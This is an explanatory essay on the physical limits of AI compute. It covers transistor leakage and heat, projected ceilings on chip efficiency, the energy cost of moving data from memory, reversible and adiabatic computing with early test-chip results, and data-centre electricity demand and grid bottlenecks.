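Leakage once seemed likely to become the main limit on chips. It grew from about 0.01% of switching power in chips with features one micrometre wide to about 10% at a tenth of a micrometre. Forecasts from the early 2000s predicted that it would exceed switching power by the end of the decade. At 10 nanoamperes per transistor, a chip with the H100's 80 billion transistors would leak 520 watts, about three quarters of the H100's maximum power.

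The forecasts failed because chip makers changed the shape of the transistor. In the FinFET, which became common in the 2010s, the gate wraps around a raised fin and controls the current better. Ho and colleagues cite a leakage figure for FinFETs that works out to about a hundredth of a watt for 80 billion transistors. They also cite a 2014 study in which leakage was less than 2% of a processor's energy use.

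The chip's surface has to shed all of this energy as heat. The H100 releases up to 700 watts from 814 square millimetres, or 86 watts per square centimetre, with roughly 10% of its transistors switching on each clock tick. If all of them switched, it would release about 860 watts per square centimetre.

Silicon could conduct that much heat. Its thermal conductivity is about 150 watts per metre per kelvin, so 86 watts per square centimetre passes through a chip 0.8 millimetres thick with a temperature difference of about 5 kelvin. Ten times as much heat needs a difference of about 46 kelvin. Moving the heat from the chip into a coolant is harder, and the maximum rate depends on the cooling system.

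Markov reported a forecast that heat would soon force 99% of a chip's transistors to stay idle at any given moment, a situation known as dark silicon. Since then, chip makers have found ways to remove more heat from each chip, and Rubin reportedly draws over three times as much power as the H100. Even if heat per square centimetre is limited, an operator can spread the same work over more silicon.

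### A ceiling for conventional chips

Ho and colleagues used these quantities to estimate how efficient CMOS processors can become. They left out leakage, which they expected to be negligible unless the voltage was very low, and added up the energy for transistors and wires:

energy per FLOP = (heat per switch × switches) + (wire capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × V²)

They assumed that each switch charges one wire and gave every quantity a range.

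| Quantity | Present chips | Assumed range at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Heat per transistor switch | 30–50 attojoules | 0.03–1 attojoule |
| Switches per FLOP | about 7,400 (H100, 8-bit) | 30–3,000 (4-bit) |
| Wire capacitance per centimetre | 2 picofarads | 0.2–2 picofarads |
| Wire length per switch | 240 nanometres | 12.5–190 nanometres |
| Supply voltage | 0.7 volt | 0.1–0.6 volt |

The lowest heat per switch is about ten times Landauer's minimum. The figure of 30 switches assumes a bare 4-bit multiplier with 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at a time.

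They then repeatedly drew random values from these ranges and calculated the efficiency for each set. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit FLOP per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction. At the middle of the ranges, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joule per FLOP.

Dividing the result by 16 gives the ceiling for 16-bit numbers, which is 207 times the H100's efficiency. Ho and colleagues interpreted this as a 50% chance that gains will end after another 207-fold improvement. Forethought used the same estimate when it allowed about a 200-fold gain "within the current paradigm".

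The next table shows how many times more efficient newer chips could become before reaching this ceiling. The figures are based on each chip's own power, with the ceiling adjusted for precision in the same way.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 210 | 420 | not listed |
| B300 | 160 | 330 | 430 |
| Rubin | 170 | 150 | 310 |

Chips have moved much closer to the ceiling for 8-bit operations than for 16-bit ones. In October 2024, Epoch AI listed Meta's MTIA chip at up to 2.1 × 10¹² 16-bit FLOP per joule. That was within a factor of 140 of the ceiling, closer than Rubin is now. If efficiency kept improving by 40% a year, closing the gaps for the B300 and Rubin would take 15 to 18 years.

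The 4-bit gap also depends on which published speed one uses. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* gives Rubin 50 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit FLOP/s at about 1.8 kilowatts, which would shrink the gap from 310 to 170. NVIDIA lists that speed for inference (running a finished model). The table uses NVIDIA's training speed, 35 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

The ceiling is probably too high. Present transistors release at least 30 times as much heat per switch as the highest value in the assumed range, and about 200 times the middle value. The industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite, which runs to 2037, projects much smaller reductions. It projects 0.6 volt, unchanged wire capacitance and a gate spacing of 38 nanometres, compared with 48 now. If wires shortened in proportion to the gate spacing, the energy per wire would fall by a factor of only about 1.7. At 0.1 volt, the leakage that the model omits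 would matter again, and Ho and colleagues accept that their treatment of leakage at low voltages needs refining.

The ceiling would also set a minimum price for each FLOP if chips became so much cheaper that electricity was the main cost. In 2023, an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000.

### The energy of moving data

Ho and colleagues based their estimate on the wires inside the arithmetic circuits, so it largely leaves out the energy of fetching data from memory. That energy depends heavily on how far each bit has to travel. *MemExplorer* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives energy figures for several kinds of memory, and *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter* (Kohli and Teissier, 2026) covers the links between chips. The table uses picojoules (10⁻¹² joule).

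| Route | Picojoules per bit | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Memory on the processor chip (SRAM) | 0.1 | Wu and colleagues |
| Interface at the edge of a chip | 0.25 | Kohli and Teissier |
| Across a chip | 0.6 | Ho and colleagues |
| Stacked memory beside the processor | 3 | Wu and colleagues |
| Copper cable, one metre | 5 | Kohli and Teissier |
| Optical link built into the processor's package | 8 | Kohli and Teissier |
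| Plug-in optical link | 13.5 | Kohli and Teissier |

The figure for stacked memory may be too low. This memory (HBM) holds most of a model's parameters while an AI chip runs the model. Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*, tested three H200s, a version of the H100 with newer memory, using a program that read data almost as fast as the chips allow. The memory drew 248 watts while delivering 4.52 terabytes per second, or 6.9 picojoules per bit. This is the safer figure for a working system, though the chips' own power readings may include more than the memory stacks.

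The next generation of high-bandwidth memory, HBM4, may not save much energy. Wu and colleagues assume it will use 2.2 picojoules per bit, based on a claimed 40% gain in efficiency. But in the model that Olgun and colleagues built from their measurements, HBM4 at its top speed uses at most 6% less energy per bit than the present generation.

Much of the energy used inside a memory stack goes into charging wires. *RPU*, a 2026 chip proposal, gives 0.2 picojoules for each millimetre a bit travels and 0.15 for each layer of the stack it passes through, compared with 0.18 for opening the row of memory cells. It estimates that a smaller stack with shorter wires would use 1.45 picojoules per bit but cost 1.8 times as much per gigabyte.

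At peak speed, the B300 uses about 0.28 picojoules for an 8-bit FLOP. Reading one 8-bit number from stacked memory takes about 200 times as much energy, at 6.9 picojoules per bit. Chips make up for this by using each number they fetch many times. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts typical data-centre chips at about 300 FLOPs for every byte they can read from memory.

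Memory also limits how much a 200-fold gain in processor efficiency would help. In the H200 test, memory drew 248 watts, about 35% of the chip's 700-watt budget. If everything else became 200 times more efficient and memory's draw stayed the same, the total would fall to about 250 watts, an overall gain of only 2.8 times. A calculation that reused its data more would gain more. For the whole chip to become 200 times more efficient, it would have to fetch far fewer bits per FLOP, use far less energy to fetch each bit, or both.

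### The data-gravity argument

Lee and Bruck (2026), in *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation*, suggest that the energy needed to move data may cap the growth of AI. They define a ratio, G_d, as the energy to move one bit one metre divided by the energy of one operation, and estimate that it is now between 200 and 1,000. They conclude that computers should compute where the data are stored.

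Lee works for SK Hynix, a memory maker that would benefit from such a shift, and the paper acknowledges support from the chairman of SK Inc. But the measurements come from other sources and look sound. For example, the paper cites Google's figure of 250 to 450 picojoules for reading 64 bits from stacked memory, or 4 to 7 picojoules per bit, which is in line with the other estimates.

The ratio is the weak point. Its values between 200 and 1,000 come from dividing the energy of a 64-bit memory read by the energy of a 32-bit operation, and are not for moving one bit one metre. At a ratio of 200, memory would use over 99% of the energy only if a program fetched new data for every operation. In the H200 test, memory used about a third of the energy.

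The high end of the range is for ordinary memory modules. With memory placed closer to the processor, the paper's ratio falls to between 190 and 366. Engineers have already reduced the energy of data movement by changing how they arrange computers, so that energy is a poor basis for predicting that physics will cap AI.

### Limits that belong to one technology

Engineers have often found ways around limits that looked firm. Markov's example is the 193-nanometre laser light that manufacturers use to print circuits. The standard formula implied that this light could not produce features smaller than about 69 nanometres. Manufacturers altered the printing pattern to compensate for blur and used the same light for chip generations labelled 45 down to 14 nanometres. Forecasts have also been too optimistic. The industry expected 10-gigahertz processors and got 3 to 4 gigahertz.

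The CMOS ceiling also applies to only one way of building chips. Ho and colleagues excluded computing in memory, optical connections, analogue circuits and circuits that recover their switching energy. Any of these might raise the ceiling, but the evidence is mixed.

Stacking memory on top of the processor shortens the wires between them. Wu and colleagues estimate that SRAM stacked this way would use 0.1 picojoule per bit. In their simulations, a chip with stacked SRAM processed 3.2 times as many tokens per joule as an H100 when reading prompts. But SRAM leaks current, and they estimate its background power at 10 to 50 watts per gigabyte, so a model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters would need 700 to 3,500 watts just to stay in memory. Extra layers also produce more heat without adding much surface for cooling.

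Markov also describes a limit set by geometry and the time signals take to travel. If distances force a parallel calculation on a flat chip to take 10,000 steps, building in three dimensions can reduce that only to about 1,000.

Another way to shorten the distances is to build a larger chip. Cerebras makes a processor from an entire silicon wafer. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the processor used much less energy on communication than the H100 because more of the data stayed on the chip. The paper also found that the processor drew more power when idle than NVIDIA's and AMD's chips, so its operator has to keep it busy to benefit.

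Chips that compute in memory have done less well in independent tests than their makers claimed. Lee and Bruck report that UPMEM, which sells memory chips with built-in processors, claimed a 20-fold gain in efficiency. An academic test found energy savings of 11–20% on some database operations and a 58% increase in energy use on others. Even in *Sangam* (2025), a simulated design for running language models inside memory, opening and reading the memory cells took most of the energy, while computation and communication took only 5–20%.

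Optical links suit longer distances because their energy use hardly rises with length. *3D Electronic-Photonic Heterogenous Interconnect Platforms Enabling Energy-Efficient Scalable Architectures* (2025) estimates, using a simplified model, that they use less energy than copper links beyond about 15 millimetres. By that estimate, optical links could replace the cables between chips but not the short wires inside a chip.

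The optical links now on sale still use more energy than a one-metre copper cable. Kohli and Teissier expect arrays of small lasers to bring the total down to about 0.75 picojoule per bit, but this estimate comes from a paper that argues for that type of laser. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (2025) projects 4.3 picojoules per bit for the design it favours.

Superconducting circuits carry current without resistance but have to be very cold. Markov described reversible circuits at 4 kelvin that released less heat than Landauer's minimum, but apparently nobody had built large ones as of 2014. Cooling a chip to that temperature takes so much energy that a superconducting chip would have to use less than one seventy-fifth of an ordinary chip's energy to save energy overall.

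Analogue circuits represent numbers as continuous amounts, such as electric charge, instead of bits. Mamaluy and colleagues point out that a digital circuit needs thousands of switches to multiply two numbers and add the result to a total, while an analogue one might need only a few transfers of charge. They aim for 1 to 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joule) per operation and argue that better digital transistors alone cannot achieve this, because the most efficient 8-bit digital circuits barely get down to 100 femtojoules.

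Ho and colleagues are far more optimistic about digital chips. Their ceiling works out to about 1.7 femtojoules for the same 8-bit operation. The two papers differ mainly over how far digital circuits can improve in practice. Mamaluy and colleagues put the physical minimum for a reliable switch at 0.4 attojoule, which is within the range Ho and colleagues assumed. Mamaluy and colleagues' target for analogue circuits is a projection from individual devices, and they say reaching it would require transistors and wiring redesigned for the purpose.

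## Checking whether reversible computing removes the heat limit

Landauer's limit applies only to machines that erase bits, so a machine that never erased anything would have no minimum heat. Landauer doubted that such a machine could be useful, because records of its intermediate results would fill its memory and it would eventually have to erase them. In 1973, Charles Bennett found a way to clear the records without erasing them, which in principle removes the minimum heat per operation. But real devices still lose some energy at every step, and the main way to reduce that loss is to run them slowly. A reversible machine therefore needs much more hardware to do the same work in the same time.

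### Compute, copy, run backwards

Bennett, in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, worked with a Turing machine, an imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a fixed list of numbered rules. An ordinary Turing machine is irreversible because two different rules can lead to the same state. Bennett gave the machine two extra tapes, both blank at the start, and had it work in three stages:

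1. Compute. The machine runs the program, and at each step it writes the number of the rule it used on a history tape. That number is enough to work out the previous state, so the machine can undo every step.
2. Copy. The machine copies the answer onto the third tape. Copying onto a blank tape destroys nothing.
3. Run backwards. The machine undoes its steps in reverse order and clears each entry on the history tape as it goes.

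The machine ends with its original input, the answer and a blank history tape. Without the copy, the backward run would have undone the answer too. Yves Lecerf had described a similar simulation in 1963, but few people noticed his paper, according to Vitányi's *Time, Space, and Energy in Reversible Computing* (2005).

Bennett also explained why such a machine has no minimum heat. Random thermal motion can push any small machine a few steps backwards. If each state could have come from m earlier states, the machine has to dissipate more than about kT ln m per step to avoid drifting back into states it was never in. A typical irreversible computer discards about one bit per operation, so m is about 2 and the minimum is Landauer's kT ln 2. In a reversible machine, each state has exactly one possible predecessor, so m is 1 and the minimum is zero.

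### AND without losing information

Chips are built from logic gates, and the usual AND gate is irreversible. The Toffoli gate can compute AND reversibly. It takes three bits, passes the first two through unchanged, and flips the third if the first two are both 1.

| Input a | Input b | Input c | Output a | Output b | Output c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
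| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The Toffoli gate's eight outputs are all different, so each output determines its input. Applying the gate twice restores the original bits. If c is 0, the third output is a AND b. If a and b are both 1, the third output is NOT c. Any logic function can be built from AND and NOT, so Toffoli gates can compute any function an ordinary chip can.

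Each AND uses up a blank bit, which the machine has to return to 0 later. Suppose it needs the AND of three bits, a, b and d. One gate writes a AND b on a blank bit. A second gate writes the AND of that bit and d on another blank bit. The machine then repeats the first gate, which sets the intermediate bit back to 0. This takes three gates instead of two and erases nothing.

### The cost in time and memory

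If an ordinary machine takes v steps to produce an answer of λ symbols, Bennett's reversible version takes exactly 4v + 4λ + 5 steps. The 4v term arises because the reversible machine does each step once forwards and once backwards, and Bennett split every step into two parts, one for writing and one for moving along the tape. A million-step calculation with a 100-symbol answer therefore takes 4,000,405 steps on the reversible machine.

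Memory is the bigger problem, because the history tape needs v + 1 squares for a calculation of v steps. Bennett reduced this by dividing the calculation into segments. After each segment the machine saves a checkpoint, a copy of its working memory, and then clears that segment's history. If the working memory has s squares, using √(v/s) segments minimizes the total storage for histories and checkpoints, at 2√(vs) squares. A calculation of 10¹² steps with a working memory of 10⁶ squares needs 2 × 10⁹ squares of temporary storage instead of 10¹². The machine clears the checkpoints by running the whole sequence of segments backwards, which doubles the time again.

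In 1989, Bennett extended this into a general trade-off between time and memory by clearing checkpoints in nested groups. The machine computes a group of segments, undoes every checkpoint except the last, and starts the next group from that one. Larger groups take less time but more memory. The table gives the time and memory needed for a calculation of 1,024 segments.

| Grouping | Segments run, forwards or backwards | Times the original work | Checkpoints stored at once |
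|---|---|---|---|
| One group of 1,024 | 2,047 | 2 | 1,024 |
| Two levels of 32 | 3,969 | 4 | 63 |
| Five levels of 4 | 16,807 | 16 | 16 |
| Ten levels of 2 | 59,049 | 58 | 11 |

For longer calculations, the reversible version's running time can grow almost in proportion to the original time, T, while its memory grows only with the logarithm of T. However, keeping the running time closer to proportional takes much more memory. If the running time grows as T to the power 1.1, the memory needs an extra factor of about 100. At a power of 1.05, the factor is about 50,000.

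These extra steps also release heat if the hardware is imperfect. A machine that does 58 times as many steps saves energy only if each step loses less than 1/58 as much energy as an ordinary step.

### Slow switching

A reversible program run on ordinary chips would save nothing, because ordinary chips dump the energy of every signal as heat. They charge each wire abruptly, which wastes ½CV². Engineers avoid most of this loss with adiabatic switching, in which the supply raises its voltage gradually over a time τ. The current is then CV/τ. Passing it through a resistance R for a time τ releases

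heat = (CV/τ)² × R × τ = (RC/τ) × CV²

The heat per switch is therefore proportional to speed, so a switch that takes ten times as long produces a tenth as much heat. The supply then lowers its voltage just as gradually and recovers most of the stored energy. Vitányi notes that the loss falls to zero only if the computation is infinitely slow.

Adiabatic switching needs reversible logic. To discharge a wire gradually, the circuit has to start from the wire's present voltage, which depends on the bit the wire holds. If nothing else in the circuit still holds that bit, the circuit can only discharge the wire abruptly, which turns the wire's stored energy into heat.

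As a rough example, a present transistor and its wire have a capacitance of about 112 × 10⁻¹⁸ farad. At 0.7 volt and an assumed resistance of 10,000 ohms, charging them abruptly wastes 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ joule, while charging them over one nanosecond wastes 6.1 × 10⁻²⁰ joule, about 450 times less.

Leakage stops this from continuing forever, because a transistor leaks for as long as the operation lasts. The table adds leakage of 1.25 × 10⁻¹³ watt, the low figure Ho and colleagues cite for modern transistors.

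| Switching time | Heat from resistance (joules) | Heat from leakage (joules) | Total as a multiple of kT ln 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nanosecond | 6.1 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁻²² | 21 |
| 10 nanoseconds | 6.1 × 10⁻²¹ | 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ | 2.6 |
| 100 nanoseconds | 6.1 × 10⁻²² | 1.3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 4.6 |
| 1 microsecond | 6.1 × 10⁻²³ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 44 |

Energy loss is lowest when each switch takes about 22 nanoseconds. Each switch then loses 5.5 × 10⁻²¹ joule, about 5,000 times less than with abrupt switching. If each transistor leaked 10 nanoamperes, as chip makers once feared, the best time would be a tenth of a nanosecond and the gain only about 21-fold. Both gains are optimistic because the calculation ignores the circuits that supply the changing voltage and counts the leakage of only one transistor per switch, although most of a chip's transistors are idle at any moment and also leak.

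In this calculation, switches with less resistance and leakage would bring the loss below kT ln 2. Michael Frank, an engineer who has worked on reversible computing since the 1990s, has argued that the fraction of signal energy reversible computers reuse could in theory approach 100% as the hardware improves. He also listed developing fast, cheap switches with low adiabatic losses among the main unsolved problems.

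Living cells show the same relation between speed and energy. In Bennett's example, an enzyme copies a gene into RNA by a chain of chemical reactions that can run in either direction, and a slight excess of raw materials pushes it forwards. If each step dissipates an energy E well below kT, the average speed is proportional to E. Bennett estimated that the genetic machinery dissipates 5 to 50 kT per step. It could dissipate less, but cells need it to run near its top speed.

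According to Bennett's *The Thermodynamics of Computation* (1982), idealised models by Edward Fredkin and Toffoli show that a computer could in principle run at a finite speed with no dissipation and no errors. *Conservative Logic* (Fredkin and Toffoli, 1982) bases its model of computation on the reversibility of physical laws and the conservation of quantities such as energy. One version uses frictionless billiard balls, whose collisions act as gates. Slight errors in the balls' paths would grow with each collision, so nobody expects to build such a machine.

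### More operations from the same power

Running reversible devices more slowly allows more operations per second on the same power, but it requires many more devices. If a device runs at a tenth of its original speed, it uses a tenth of the energy per operation, so it draws a hundredth of the power. The original power supply can then run a hundred such devices, which together do ten times as many operations per second as the single fast one.

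In general, while resistance is the main loss,

operations per second ∝ √(power × number of devices)

Quadrupling the number of devices doubles the computation without any extra power. Doubling only the power increases the computation by just 41%, while doubling both the power and the number of devices doubles the computation.

Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the London startup Vaire Computing, made the same argument to FirstPrinciples, a science site. Halving the clock speed cuts a chip's power to a quarter, so twice as many chips do the same work for half the power.

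The electricity saved by running adiabatic chips slowly may not cover the price of the extra chips. If adiabatic chips matched the H100's 2023 price and, at full speed, its power use, two of them at half speed would cost $60,000 and use $1,500 of electricity over five years, for a total of $61,500. One H100 does the same work for $33,000, including electricity. At constant chip prices, slowing down saves money only if a chip's electricity at full speed would cost more than the chip. An operator that cannot get more power might still choose to run more chips slowly.

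### What the test chips have shown

Researchers have demonstrated very low losses mainly in cold superconducting circuits, such as the small reversible ones that Markov described. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, reports on a more recent superconducting device, a memory bit rather than reversible logic, that uses an estimated five times the minimum energy at −269 °C. If that means Landauer's minimum at the device's own temperature, then even with a perfect refrigerator the total would be five times the minimum at room temperature, or about 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joule. Amir notes that refrigeration considerably shrinks the device's claimed million-fold advantage over present chips.

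Vaire has the most prominent results on ordinary silicon. Kahn (2025) reported in *Fortune* in May that the company's first tests suggested its components could halve the electricity used for many computations, including those in AI, though nobody had independently verified this. Vaire's first test chip, Ice River, combines simple logic with a resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth like a pendulum so that the chip can reuse it on the next cycle. Earley told eeNews Europe that the company had put most of its effort into the resonator and deliberately kept the logic, which consists of shift registers and adders, simple and unoptimised.

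TechRadar reported that Ice River used about 30% less energy than a standard processor in tests in August 2025. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* lists energy-recovery factors of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, at 500 megahertz on a 22-nanometre process, with 1.0 as the threshold for proof of concept. It dates Vaire's announcement to March 2025, which does not fit the other reports. If the factor is the energy used by a conventional circuit divided by the energy used by Vaire's, the capacitor array used 44% less energy and the adder used 29% less, which matches TechRadar's figure.

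Even if the measurements are right, a factor of 1.41 equals about one year of the usual 40% annual improvement in AI chips. The result is also for an adder, which does far less than a processor. Earley says the second chip is meant to be competitive in performance, power and area. *Vaire Computing*, the company's entry in the programme of the AI Infra Summit trade conference, describes "a pathway to production silicon this decade", but this is the company's forecast and no measurements support it yet. *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (2026), from the German technology magazine t3n, called the component promising but said that further demonstrators had to follow.

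The published results confirm that a chip made with standard methods can recover part of its energy, but they do not show the hundredfold or thousandfold gains that physics allows.

### Errors, inputs and outputs

A reversible machine still has to erase some bits. Errors are the hardest cause of erasure to avoid, because correcting one moves its entropy into check bits that the machine must eventually clear. In the formula Reilly and Lloyd used, an error probability of ε per operation adds about ε log₂(1/ε) bits of entropy per operation.

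| Errors per operation | Bits to erase per operation | Most operations per joule at 300 kelvin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 3.5 × 10²² |
| 1 in a billion | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁸ |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 7 × 10³³ |

These are the best possible figures. A simpler design that reset one check bit after every operation would erase one bit per operation however rare the errors were, so it would release at least the Landauer limit of heat each time. To release less, it would have to compress the check bits reversibly before erasing them, or check less often.

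Reversible gates could keep errors rare without dissipating much energy per operation. An ordinary gate dissipates all the signal energy that protects it from noise, so making it more reliable means dissipating more. A reversible gate can use an equally strong signal and recover most of its energy.

Bennett's method leaves both the input and the answer in memory, so the machine still has to deal with the input. A longer version of the method can clear the input too if the answer determines it and a program exists that computes the input from the answer. Most useful calculations do not meet these conditions. Vitányi adds that compressing a record before erasing it reduces the heat. The minimum number of bits to erase is then the length of the shortest program that can reproduce the record, but finding that program can take an impractically long time.

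For AI, the minimum energy for the erasures at the end of a calculation is tiny. If a chatbot exchange contains 10,000 tokens of 17 bits each, erasing it at 300 kelvin takes at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joule.

### Counting set-up, measurement and reset

Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, argue that a limit on the scale of Landauer's still applies to reversible and quantum machines. In their analysis, a system that works in a repeating cycle, reuses its memory and ends each cycle with the same entropy it started with can learn at most Q/(kT ln 2) bits about its environment by releasing heat Q. This is the same number of bits that Landauer's limit would let it erase.

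In the first version of their paper, from February 2026, they applied this to quantum computers. Quantum gates are reversible, but the machine has to put its qubits into a known state before it starts, measure them to get an answer, and reset the ones it uses to correct errors. They argued that Landauer's figure is still the right benchmark once these operations are counted, and that quantum hardware can only get closer to it or need fewer steps. A later version leaves this passage out.

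The argument holds only if it counts everything the machine uses, as Takahashi and Hayashi show with a counterexample. If the machine gets n blank bits from outside and the energy used to blank them isn't counted, reversible gates can copy n unknown bits onto them with arbitrarily little heat, so the bits learned per joule have no upper limit. Counting the blank memory restores the limit, because a machine that runs repeatedly has to blank its memory again.

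This accounting is reasonable for any system that runs for a long time with a fixed amount of memory. But it limits the number of new bits a system learns and keeps per joule, and a reversible machine may do any number of operations for each of those bits. The argument therefore doesn't restore the ceilings on FLOP per joule derived from counting erasures inside a multiplier.

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP might update a trillion parameters 100,000 times. A machine that undid all its intermediate work but erased 100 bits per parameter at each update would erase 10¹⁹ bits, which takes at least 0.03 joule. The same run would use about 12 gigawatt-hours at the peak efficiency of Colossus 2.

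### Whether neural networks suit the method

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. This step has the same form as the Toffoli gate, taking a, b and a total c and returning a, b and c + ab. Subtracting ab restores the old total, so the step is reversible as long as the machine keeps a and b. It usually needs to keep the parameters anyway.

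Rounding brings back a heat limit because it discards bits. A floating-point addition usually drops the last digits of its result, and if each operation dropped ten bits, the ceiling would return to Forethought's 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Designers can avoid most of the loss by adding up 8-bit products in a 32-bit total and rounding once at the end. A sum of 1,000 products takes 2,000 FLOPs and then discards only 24 bits, or 0.012 bits per FLOP.

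Other parts of a network also lose information. A common operation replaces every negative number with zero, so the input can't always be recovered from the output. The machine can keep the input and undo the operation later, or designers can choose layers that are reversible overall. One such layer splits its data into halves x and y, adds a function of y to x, and then adds a function of the new x to y. Subtracting in the opposite order recovers both halves, even if the functions are irreversible. Machine-learning researchers already use layers like this to save memory during training.

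Neural networks also tolerate slow hardware better than most programs, because a large matrix multiplication splits into many parts that can run at the same time. But some steps have to wait for earlier ones. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token passes through every layer in order. A model that takes a hundredth of a second per token on present chips would take ten seconds per token on devices 1,000 times slower.

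Fetching data from memory would limit the gain further. Even if reversible arithmetic used no energy, a chip like the H200 would be only about 2.8 times as efficient, unless the memory and wires also recovered their energy.

### The ceiling that replaces Landauer's

With reversible hardware, the most a machine can compute on a given power supply depends on how much hardware it has and how long its users can wait. Colossus 2, for example, has the capacity of 1.475 million H100s, whose chips would cover about 1,200 square metres. The table assumes that the site's power stays fixed and that it uses adiabatic chips with no leakage, which are as efficient as present chips when run at full speed.

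| Gain in computation | Speed of each chip | H100 equivalents in hardware | Area of silicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | a tenth | 148 million | 0.12 square kilometres |
| 100 times | a hundredth | 15 billion | 12 square kilometres |
| 1,000 times | a thousandth | 1.5 trillion | 1,200 square kilometres |

A thousandfold gain at fixed power would need a million times as much hardware, which nobody could supply soon. Better switches would reduce the hardware needed, because they lose less energy at a given speed. Even a thousandfold gain is far short of the 15-million-fold gap between Colossus 2 and Landauer's limit at ten erasures per FLOP, so a shortage of hardware would stop a reversible machine built from present devices long before it reached that limit.

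Stacking would save floor space, but it would not reduce the amount of silicon needed. Cooling removes heat through a surface, so adding layers to a stack of ordinary chips would gain nothing if the stack already ran as hot as its cooling allowed. With adiabatic chips, a stack of 100 layers, each running at a tenth of the speed, could do ten times the computation of a single full-speed layer while releasing the same heat.

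## Adding power and cooling on Earth

An AI company that can't get more computation out of each joule can still buy more energy and more chips. On Earth, slow grid connections and scarce parts limit this growth first, and the final limit is the rate at which the planet can lose heat.

### How much electricity AI uses now

The International Energy Agency estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts and 17% more than in 2024. Electricity use by centres built mainly for AI grew by 50%. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) gives their consumption as 155 TWh, an average of about 18 gigawatts, or 0.5% of the electricity the world generated.

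Other counts are higher. The Energy Institute, a professional body for the energy industry, puts the use of all data centres in 2025 at 788 TWh, based on data from S&P Global. Our World in Data attributes almost two-thirds of the difference to cryptocurrency mining, which the IEA leaves out. The rest probably arises because S&P Global starts from installed capacity and assumes how much of it operators use. That assumption greatly affects the total. The IEA puts the world's data-centre capacity at 120 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. Running constantly at full power, that capacity would use about 1,050 TWh a year, roughly twice the IEA's estimate of data-centre consumption in 2025.

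Earlier in 2026, the IEA projected that data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity, with use by AI-focused centres tripling to 465 TWh. Its November outlook raises the total to roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). That figure comes from the Stated Policies Scenario, which is based on policies governments have already set out. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, a Turkish report on the same outlook, says AI centres will use an extra 350 TWh a year within four years, more than Great Britain consumes.

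Forecasts that extend recent trends are much higher. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, calculates that AI data centres in the United States alone could need 100 gigawatts by 2030. The IEA's 465 TWh is an average of 53 gigawatts for the whole world. Even at 60% of capacity, the low end of Epoch AI's range for large sites, the American centres would average 60 gigawatts. The IEA expects slower growth mainly because it accounts for construction bottlenecks.

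The record for a single site's power is doubling every ten months, and several sites are now near or above a gigawatt. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 megawatts, behind New Carlisle and Colossus 2. The IEA tracks 93 large AI sites by satellite. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* reports that their capacity grew tenfold in 24 months, to 17 gigawatts in September 2026, and should reach about 50 gigawatts once they are finished.

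### What slows the building

Grid connections are the most common complaint. Tom's Hardware reports that a renewable power plant takes one to five years to build, about as long as some very large data centres, but that transmission lines can take three to five times longer. Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026) describes record connection queues, which can keep power plants from delivering electricity that customers want. In Denmark, Finland, Texas and Northern Virginia, developers have planned far more data-centre capacity than the grids can now support, and the IEA does not expect them to build all of it.

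The world has plenty of electricity for today's data centres, but the centres cluster in a few places. They use over a fifth of Ireland's electricity and more than a quarter of Virginia's.

Some developers avoid the queue by generating power on site, usually with gas turbines. xAI (now SpaceXAI) opened a 140-megawatt data centre in 122 days this way. But the IEA calculates that a site without a grid connection needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its load, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in demand. Turbines are also scarce. Orders rose 70% in 2025, and blades are in short supply. American developers plan about 180 gigawatts of gas plants linked to data centres, nearly as much as the EU's entire gas capacity, but the IEA estimates that 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas plants may be powering data centres by 2030.

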